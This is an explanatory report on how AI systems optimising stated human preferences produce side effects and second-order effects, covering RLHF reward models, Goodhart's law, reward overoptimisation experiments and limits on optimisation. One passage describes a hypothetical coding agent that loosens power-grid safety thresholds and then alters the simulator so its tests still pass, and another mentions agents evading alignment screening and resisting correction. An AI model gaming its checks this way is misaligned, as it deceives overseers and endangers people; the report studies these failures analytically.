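# How designers anticipate second-order effects when AI systems optimise stated human preferences

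## Stated preferences and how they become an objective

Many AI systems act on what people have said they want. A chat assistant follows a typed request, and the company behind it has usually trained the model on judgements from people it paid to compare answers. A software agent books a flight from a one-line instruction. A streaming service asks for ratings. In each case somebody turns words or judgements into an objective, the quantity or instruction that developers build or train a system to satisfy as well as it can. The objective nearly always captures only part of what those people care about, which makes it a proxy objective.

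A system can fully meet an objective based on stated preferences and still leave people worse off. Some of the harm is immediate, but some appears months later because people change their habits, lose skills or rearrange their lives around what the system does. To foresee these later changes, designers need to know what people told the system, how they told it, and what was left out.

The worry goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory running on a program for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose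 which we really desire". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called one version of the problem "negative side effects", in which a designer writes an objective about a single task, ignores the rest of the environment, and gets a system that damages it.

### Three kinds of preference

Suppose a woman tells her streaming service that she wants documentaries, and she rates the ones she watches highly. On weeknights, though, she watches episodes of a crime serial until one in the morning. When a friend asks her in spring how she would have liked to spend those winter evenings, she says one good film a week with her partner and bed by eleven.

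Her request and marks express a stated preference, which is what a person says they want. The viewing log points to a revealed preference, which is what a person's choices suggest they want. The answer in spring comes closest to an endorsed preference, which is what a person would still want after reflecting and seeing the consequences. A service that followed her stated preference would fill her screen with documentaries. If it followed her revealed preference, it would start the next episode automatically, and if it followed her endorsed preference, it would sometimes suggest nothing.

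Companies choose whether to optimise for stated preferences or behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes how the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, relied on customers' ratings of DVDs. Netflix later found behaviour more useful for its business objectives and turned to engagement, then to whether subscribers stayed. This is evidence about what serves the business, but it doesn't show whether viewers were glad of the change.

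Stated preferences have well-known faults. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people may not report honestly and that the phrasing of a question can change the answer. Often people have no definite preference to report. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites research in which people form a preference while they think through a new situation. Choices are no more reliable. Someone may click on a link without benefiting from it, and Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment that found "negative engagement", clicks that people made because they could not find what they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks there would have made the site worse to use.

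Endorsed preferences seem like the right target, but they are the hardest to observe. The woman's answer in spring is another statement, different from her original request only in what she knew when she made it. Her answer also depends on when she is asked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement relative to the moment at which the person looks back, so her answers in spring and ten years later could disagree. Franklin and colleagues point out that theorists often idealise preferences as those a person would have with full information, calm and enough time, yet some people feel that their truest preferences show in the emotional parts of life. The choice of conditions for reflection therefore favours some answers over others.

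*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) measures how much people lose when they put their wishes into words, for a narrow kind of decision. The study analysed 267 American adults, who each chose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose among similar lotteries on their behalf. One agent, running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5, received only the written instructions, and another received only the 13 choices. Ellis and Huang compared both agents' predictions with the same person's choices on 13 new pairs. The instructions predicted 71% of those choices and the past choices predicted 74%. As few as two past choices did as well as the written instructions. Instructions that an AI system wrote for the same task performed about as well as the full record of choices, which suggests that the information could be put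 into words but that people had trouble doing so. They also had trouble recognising this, and did no better than chance when they picked which agent should act for them.

The three-point gap is small. Ellis and Huang scored both agents against later choices, so the experiment compares two ways of predicting revealed preference. It does not test whether people would have endorsed those choices on reflection. A lottery also involves no skill that people could lose or family habit that an agent could disrupt.

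### Routes into the system

The simplest way to turn a preference into an objective is to give the system a direct instruction. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and receives a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller had a preference about layovers but did not think to mention it. According to Gabriel (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, technical researchers broadly agree that systems should not take instructions so literally, but they do not agree on what systems should aim at instead. The options include what the person intended, what they would want if informed and rational, and what is good for them, and these can conflict.

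Developers also collect preferences as ratings. A person gives a film four stars, or an answer five points out of seven, and developers treat the number as a measure of how much the person likes it. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns against this because ratings vary with the exact question, the rater's mood, the reference points on the screen and the time since the person watched the film. A four-star rating given on the night may therefore record something different from one given a month later.

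Surveys can include people who never use the system and collect information that ratings cannot, such as which activities people would rather keep doing themselves. Developers can turn the answers into written principles. Anthropic's "Collective Constitutional AI" project, published in October 2023 and cited in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), used public input to align a language model. Developers also write their own rules. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how OpenAI used classifiers built on GPT-4 itself to judge whether the model's outputs broke a set of human-written rules, then used the results as a reward signal.

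An objective based on what people say they want depends on who is asked and what they are asked for. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports a study in which researchers gathered rules for AI behaviour from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States and found that these differed from the developers' rules. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues for collecting values, the criteria behind people's choices, because preferences rest on people's current understanding of their options. This weakness of preferences matters when the system is about to change those options.

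### Learning from comparisons

Pairwise comparison has shaped language models more than any other way of turning stated preferences into an objective. A person sees two outputs and says which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to answer. They could also call the clips equal or say that they could not compare them. The researchers left the pairs that contractors could not compare out of the data.

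To get from choices to an objective, the researchers used a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) is a score for output a. If a and another output have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers a is 50%. That chance rises to about 73% if a scores one point higher, and to about 95% if it scores three points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

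The scores come from a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human judgements. For each recorded pair, the formula gives the probability that the network currently assigns to the choice the person made. Training adjusts the network to make those probabilities, taken together, as high as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Because only the differences matter, adding ten points to every answer to a given question leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

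Once the reward model is ready, it scores answers in place of people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the researchers used for an initial round of training. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, with each set yielding 6 to 36 pairs. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its earlier version to limit overoptimisation, the pursuit of a proxy objective past the point where doing so still improves what people care about.

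The contractors preferred the new model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with about a hundredth of the parameters to those of the original. The training method is still in use. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) calls it the standard pipeline and fits a separate reward model to each user.

The number this process produces is still an imperfect measure of what people care about. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the writers meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. Early on, they asked contractors to judge whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question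 because it "required too much speculation" about how people would use the answer. Contractors comparing two texts on a screen can judge the texts but can only guess at the delayed effects, such as what follows from relying on such texts for a year, so those effects reach the reward model only through guesswork.

Defenders of the method can accept all of this. The Bradley-Terry formula is a workable way to turn labels into something a computer can optimise, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that using it does not imply that human values really are a single number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws the stricter conclusion that preferences carry information about people's values and can serve as proxies for them, but should not be the target.

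### Direct effects, side effects and second-order effects

Amodei and colleagues illustrate side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room, where the quickest path goes through a vase of water. The box's new position is the direct effect, the change that the objective specifies. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the system causes in something its objective does not include. If the objective rewards only moving the box, breaking the vase carries no penalty, and the robot will break it to save even a tiny amount of time. Side effects need not be bad, and Amodei and colleagues observe that there is no need to avoid one that everyone likes.

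Now suppose that after the third broken vase, the people in the office stop bringing in flowers. This is a second-order effect, one that arises from how people, skills, habits or institutions respond to a system's direct effects or side effects. "Side effect" describes what changed (something outside the objective), while "second-order" describes how the change came about, so one event can be both. The causal route matters to a designer because an inspection of the room will find a broken vase the same afternoon, whereas the flowers disappear only over weeks, through other people's decisions.

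In a fuller, hypothetical case, a family of four installs a home assistant that controls the calendar, the grocery orders and the kitchen appliances. They tell it that they want more rest and more outings. Most evenings they cook together, slowly and with some arguing, but they don't mention this because it has never occurred to them that it might stop. The assistant looks for free time, finds that dinner takes over an hour of four people's time, and starts doing the cooking itself. Meals are now ready at half past six, everyone rests more, and the family goes out most weekends, so both of their stated preferences are met.

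The family stops cooking together within days. This is a side effect, since the assistant removed the shared activity directly and the objective never mentioned it. The family then loses skill because it has stopped practising, though the assistant did nothing directly to anyone's ability. The parents become slower and less confident, and the younger child never learns the dishes that the older one could make at the same age. Finally, the family loses the habit of gathering. Cooking had brought four people into one room at the same hour, and without it they gradually start eating whenever they are hungry. This can eventually affect the objective itself. If the family used to plan its outings while cooking, it may end up with fewer of them, or only those the assistant arranges.

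Research on behaviour gives the links in this chain some support. Franklin and colleagues collect evidence that practice builds capability, that people avoid activities they find difficult, and that they tend to prefer what comes easily to them. If so, cooking in the evening becomes less attractive to the family the longer they go without doing it. But the framework is a proposal based on other people's findings, and it does not establish how quickly these effects would follow one another in a given home, or whether all of them would occur.

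Asking the family for feedback along the way might not reveal much. If the assistant asked for a rating every Sunday, the ratings would probably be high. If it offered a choice between a quiet evening with dinner ready and an evening of peeling onions after work, most tired people would choose the quiet evening and mean it. Each comparison covers only one evening, but the loss builds up over several hundred, and the family was never asked to choose between those cumulative outcomes.

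It may not be a loss, either. The family gave up something with experiential value, which is the value of taking part in an activity apart from its result, though the dinners themselves may well have improved. But in another house one parent did nearly all the work while the others hovered, and after a year that parent might endorse every part of the change. Both families could have given the assistant exactly the same instruction.

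## How optimisation sacrifices what the objective leaves out

The family with the home assistant lost its cooking evenings because cooking took hours that could go to rest and outings, and the objective gave the assistant no reason to keep any of those hours for cooking. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When the family planned its own week, the amount of rest and the number of outings were a reasonable guide to how well things were going, but they became a worse guide once the assistant maximised both.

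The adage is too vague for a designer to use. Optimising a proxy objective often helps, at least for a while, so a designer needs to know when it starts to hurt and how badly.

### Three activities and nine hours

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits the attributes jointly, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as the constraint permits.

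Suppose the family has nine free hours a week to divide between rest, outings and cooking together, and the true value of a week is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each. Each extra hour of an activity is therefore worth less than the one before. The family mentioned only rest and outings, so the proxy is the sum of the square roots for those two.

| | Rest | Outings | Cooking | Proxy | True value |
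|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| Partway | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| Fully optimised | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The assistant does some good at first, because the family was short of rest and moving two hours out of cooking raises both true value and the proxy. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true value falls, so the proxy alone doesn't show that anything has changed. Most of the damage comes late. The family stays better off than it was at the start until cooking drops to about 1.3 hours a week, and losing those remaining hours lowers true value from 5.06 to 4.24. Restoring half an hour of cooking would then lower the proxy by 0.12 and raise true value by 0.59.

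Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its minimum, which explains the zero in the last row. Suppose the robot stopped with an hour still allocated to cooking. It could raise the proxy further by moving a few minutes of that hour to rest, so it would not have finished optimising.

This need not leave anyone worse off. A family that began with half an hour of rest, half an hour of outings and eight hours of cooking would start and end with a value of 4.24. The paper's main theorem therefore gives two conditions under which fully optimising any incomplete proxy pushes true value below any chosen level. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact.)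 Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough minimum. Cooking cannot fall below zero hours, which limits the family's loss. Savings can fall far below zero, so an assistant that ignored the family's bank balance could do much more harm.

Trade-offs usually turn bad because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the gain in true value from putting a little more of the shared resource into it. For the family, that resource is time. At the start, extra time is worth about 0.35 per hour if it goes to rest and 0.22 if it goes to cooking, so the assistant is right to move time from cooking to rest. At three hours each, the figures are equal. Beyond that point, every minute moved loses more value than it gains, and the last minutes of cooking are the most valuable. The trade-off condition holds if sensitivities fall towards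 zero in this way and both value and the constraint are sums of separate terms for each attribute, with each unit of an attribute using at least some minimum amount of the resource.

The same arithmetic applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a streaming or news service, which has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise for revenue and engagement quality. True value rises briefly, levels off and then drops below where it began. The same happens for every other pair the designers could have chosen.

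### Where the model fits and where it strains

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), questioned several of the paper's assumptions. One complained that the result depended heavily on assuming that more of each attribute is always better. The reviewer added that the main theorem, put in plain words, is close to a tautology, since moving arbitrarily far must do arbitrary damage unless there is some way to move arbitrarily far without it. Another reviewer doubted that a fixed list of numbers could represent what people want at all, and objected that no AI system had the general abilities the model assumes. The objection about abilities is weaker now that companies sell agents for open-ended work.

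I think the result is more useful than the complaint about tautology suggests, because designers often assume that the things they left out will stay roughly the same. The model shows that this is a poor default whenever the omitted thing competes for time, money or attention with something in the objective. But if the family plans its outings while cooking, some cooking helps to produce outings, and a capable assistant would keep that much of it. The model excludes such cases because it assumes that more of any attribute always uses up capacity. Omitted activities are therefore most likely to be sacrificed when they contribute nothing to the stated goals, which is often true of things people do for their own sake.

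The model also assumes that a break from cooking doesn't change how much value the family gets from it. If the family resumes its three hours of cooking, true value returns to 5.20 at once. A real family would have less skill and perhaps less interest after the break, so the model includes the loss of cooking but leaves out these second-order effects.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can travel to a highly rewarded goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for an intermediate state on the way, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there permanently. A home assistant whose objective rewards empty calendar slots, because outings need them, could likewise end up keeping the calendar empty.

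### How much a safe objective would have to specify

The obvious fix is to add more goals to the objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how long the list of goals would have to be. It considers objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them, and an agent that knows its environment and picks the highest-scoring policy (a rule for choosing actions).

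Marklund and colleagues use the running example of a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its objective depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the outage count, and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. It now scores well on both measures, but a catastrophic blackout has become much more likely. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer could rule out this behaviour once somebody had thought of it, but they worry that there are too many such failures to list in advance.

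They turn the worry into a lower bound. For the agent's expected performance to reach a chosen safety threshold, the proxy must satisfy

information about true preferences ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL factor

The left side is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the proxy reveals about what people really want. A single pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the safety the designer demands with what an agent would achieve by optimising an objective unrelated to human preferences. In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one attainable outcome in a thousand is safe and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety, the KL factor is about 4 bits, rising to about 9 bits if only one in a million is safe.

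Attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The bound uses the figure for the most attainable outcome. It includes this factor because describing one good outcome isn't enough. The family could describe a perfect week in detail, but if a child falls ill or the oven breaks, that week is no longer available, and the assistant needs a description of the next best one, and of the one after that. If any given outcome is attainable one time in a million, the designer needs something like a million entries. Multiplying by 4 bits gives 4 million bits. The largest experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used 300,000 comparisons, which provide at most 300,000 bits.

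Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. An outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of terabytes. I think this estimate is the weakest part of the case. The KL factor grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. For it to contribute even one terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. They may be that rare among random strings of log data, but it is much less obvious that they are that rare among the futures a working company could reach.

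The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Someone who learned that a blackout on Tuesday is terrible would then learn nothing about a blackout on Wednesday. People generalise far better than this, and so do reward models. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into independent groups and every outcome in a group is equally good. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of groups instead of single outcomes. They argue that the factor can remain in the millions or billions, but their argument covers only a special case in which the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances.

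I doubt this special case is typical. The bound has the attainability of the easiest group to reach in its denominator, so one broad group that the agent can nearly always reach shrinks it to a few bits. "A week much like last week" looks like such a group in most homes. The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to which outcomes are reachable, but kitchens and power grids exist because people wanted what they provide. Safe objectives may still be hard to write, but the astronomical figures depend on assumptions that everyday settings may not meet.

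The theorem's other strong assumption is that the agent knows the true environment and finds the exact policy that maximises the proxy. Under the same conditions a random or simple policy is harmless, because it takes skill to loosen a safety threshold without breaking the software. Developers usually train current systems for a limited time and then freeze them. Marklund and colleagues say that such systems do not explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective once in use, but they consider it an open problem whether the systems behave as if they did. The bound is best read as a warning about what happens as agents become more capable under a fixed objective.

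*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe by placing performance on a scale between two reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a city in the game Minecraft turning into randomly chosen blocks. Performance V is η-catastrophic if V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value, so η = 1 means that the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than a random world. A broken vase puts performance below baseline but is far from a catastrophe, as is the family's fall from 5.06 to 4.24. The paper also calls a reference value in an early version of the other paper problematic. That value was based on an agent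 that pursues an unrelated goal, so its meaning depends on what such an agent would happen to achieve. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which an agent with catastrophic values can get through screening by an imperfect alignment technique.

### What experiments have measured

Theorems of this kind describe limits but don't establish how quickly a real language model reaches them. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold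 model scored its answers.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

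reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the one it started from, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the model. The constant α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces that improvement. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

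The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The researchers were surprised that a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one.

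Gao and colleagues use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) of four ways a proxy can fail under Goodhart's law. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true score plus random noise, so picking the highest proxy score partly selects for noise. If the noise varies as much as the true score and both follow a bell curve, only half of the apparent gain is real. The real gain is still positive, so this kind of noise cannot explain a fall in the gold score. The other three kinds are extremal, where extreme scores occur in unfamiliar conditions and the old correlation breaks down; causal, where the proxy and the goal were correlated without one causing the other; and adversarial, where somebody games the measure. The failure in the family's case does not depend on noise, since the assistant in the worked example measures rest and outings perfectly.

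Later work has found the same curve in other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted them with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Length was one suspected cause, because models can learn to win comparisons by writing more. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not remove overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

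The newest measurements, by Aouad and colleagues, connect overoptimisation to the amount of preference data. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting model that the developer allows. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

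A model that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective, which gives the limit from K. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. At best, the optimiser picks the highest of 2M draws from a bell curve, and that maximum grows very slowly as M increases. If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper bound from about 3.9 standard deviations to about 5.2. A developer who raises the divergence budget faster than log M gains nothing and risks overoptimising.

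The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues are good, but they leave one large gap for this report because the gold score is itself a reward model, trained on judgements of text on a screen. They therefore measured how a weak proxy departs from a stronger one. If both proxies leave out cooking, the curves would not show its loss, and true value could start falling well before the gold score peaks.

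### Optimising less

If the harm comes from optimising a proxy too far, a designer can have the system stop earlier. In the family's case the margin for error is wide, because stopping anywhere between 5 and 1.3 hours of cooking leaves the family better off than before.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* and call it Goldilocks' Law. They start from policies that are as good as possible without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. The agent then shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores, but pays a penalty for moving away from that starting distribution:

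choose P to maximise λ × (expected proxy score) − KL(P, starting distribution)

A larger λ means stronger optimisation. However few bits a designer can communicate, some combination of proxy and λ improves on the starting point, provided that the starting policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem shows only that a good combination exists, so it doesn't help a designer choose λ for a proxy they already have.

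Developers of language models already use a penalty of this form. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used one to keep their model close to its earlier version. The penalty seems to help less than one might hope, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

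Divergence is also a poor measure of consequences. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. A home assistant that differs from its earlier version only in starting dinner at five o'clock has diverged very little, but the change ends the cooking evenings. Penalties on side effects, by contrast, measure changes in the world.

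Early stopping is simple and needs no reference model during training. The developer halts training, or limits how many answers the system may choose from, before the true score starts to fall. To find that point, the developer needs some way to check true value that the optimiser isn't using.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation when the system chooses an action. Marklund and colleagues list it among the ways to limit optimisation power. The designer starts with a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as the weekly plans that families make. The system ranks these plans by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how common each is. With q = 10%, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm, however one measures it, is therefore at most ten times that of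 an ordinary plan. A maximiser would always choose the plan that scores highest, even if people almost never make such a plan, but a quantilizer would be very unlikely to choose it.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution, and it weakens when the system chooses repeatedly. Suppose that 5% of ordinary family weeks include no cooking together. Such weeks free up time, so they would rank near the top, and a 10% quantilizer could pick them up to half the time. Any one of these weeks is normal, but a year in which they make up half the weeks is unusual, and the family would lose skill and habit over the course of that year. A designer could apply the method to whole years instead, but would then need a base distribution of years and a proxy that can score them.

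Another approach is to optimise briefly and then revise the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can safely optimise an incomplete proxy for a short distance if the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities at that moment and the robot does not waste resources. At the family's starting point, those attributes are rest and outings, which are what the family asked for. The guarantee ends when all three activities are at three hours each. At that point their sensitivities are equal and true value is highest. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that working out the sensitivities requires the true value function, and a designer who had that function could use it as the objective. Asking people again at intervals, or inferring what they left out, gives at best an approximation.

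All these methods leave the designer to decide how much optimisation is too much. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate that point in advance. Developers can't write down their full intent, and training never satisfies the written objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for good parameters ends before finding the best ones. Without a mathematical description of the resulting gap, developers can't tell a harmless one from one that becomes disastrous under strong optimisation. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, and that without one developers risk losing control of it. The conclusion about losing control relies on the further claim that capable agents tend to resist correction.

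Aouad and colleagues' results qualify the first part of this. In a controlled setting, with a gold model to check against, developers can predict roughly how the divergence budget should grow with the data. The prediction covers only what the gold model scores. Optimising less also has a drawback, since a system held close to ordinary behaviour will find fewer of the unusual solutions that make it worth having. For the family, stopping in time means stopping before cooking falls below 1.3 hours a week, which requires someone to track cooking hours even though no one mentioned cooking.

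## When what people say they want differs from what they endorse later

Suppose the family had remembered to mention cooking. Before switching the assistant on, the parents and children talk it over and agree that they won't miss the evenings in the kitchen. They then tell it to take over dinner. Their stated preference is now complete and sincere, but they could still be wrong, because none of them has lived through a year in which nobody cooks.

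Part of the trouble is that the family only considered whether they would mind not making dinner. A year later, they may care about how often all four of them are in the same room. Their wishes also conflict. Each of them sincerely wants dinner on the table at six on a Tuesday, but on a Sunday morning they want just as sincerely to belong to a family that cooks.

### Crisps, salad and the length of a visit

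*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models online platforms whose users have conflicting wishes. It starts with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps before noticing. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody moves it out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

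The model treats a person scrolling through posts or videos as two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. A forward-looking self gets to choose whether to stay only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. The forward-looking self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive self will do there. Kleinberg and colleagues count the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

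Two formulas follow:

expected net value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected number of items in a visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while the forward-looking self is still interested, and W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The chance that this interest continues after each item is q, and p, which the paper calls "moreishness", is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self. In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the person wanted. The second covers the overrun, during which the person gets nothing from the items and loses W on each one.

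Take W = 1 and v = 1.4, and let the platform try out different content:

| Content | Items per visit | Net value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 | 2 |
| More moreish (p = 1/2, q = 0.8) | 6 | 1 |
| More moreish still (p = 2/3, q = 0.8) | 7 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer (p = 0, q = 6/7) | 7 | 2.8 |

A platform that observes only the length of visits cannot distinguish seven items that somebody enjoyed from five they enjoyed and two they couldn't stop themselves watching. If the content's moreishness, p, rises above two-thirds, a visit leaves the person worse off, and their forward-looking self stops opening the app. As p increases, the platform therefore sees engagement climb steadily and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the person with a net value of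 exactly zero. The same is true in their example where moreish content is also more enjoyable, although value and engagement can rise together for a while in that case.

In this model, the platform's only goal is to make users happy. It errs because it treats behaviour as preference, so removing the profit motive would not correct the error. A well-meaning volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank posts by a person's past activity would make the same mistake.

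Stated preferences can also be impulsive. A thumbs-up tapped a second after reading an answer may be as impulsive as a click on a video, whereas an instruction written with time to think probably reflects the person's longer-term goals more closely. A designer who collects both has two stated preferences from the same person, and they may conflict.

The model favours platforms more than it appears to. It assumes that people correctly predict what an average visit will be worth to them, and that anyone who expects to lose stays away, so net value never falls below zero. In reality, people who overestimate that worth can keep returning to a platform that makes them worse off. The model also leaves out habit, since past visits do not change how much a person enjoys the next one.

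### Steering a system that watches what people do

If people's behaviour misleads the platform, they could deliberately behave differently. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much foresight that requires. In its model, the forward-looking self decides whether to engage with a recommendation and the impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm tries to maximise total engagement and uses each response to update its estimate of what kind of user it has.

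One of Shirali's examples is a person who plays music while working. Calm pieces suit the work, but the listener is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and hard to switch off. The singer's songs produce longer sessions, so the algorithm favours them. To get calm music, the listener has to turn the singer down, and each refusal means giving up a song that would have been worth something. When enough other users really do want the singer, refusing pays off only if

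1 / (1 − γ) > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the value of an item to the listener and γ is the weight they give to the next recommendation relative to the present one. The left side is the listener's effective horizon, roughly the number of recommendations ahead that they take into account. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the horizon must exceed 5. If the singer is worth 9, it must exceed 10. Listeners with a shorter horizon accept the singer every time, and the algorithm has no reason to offer them anything else.

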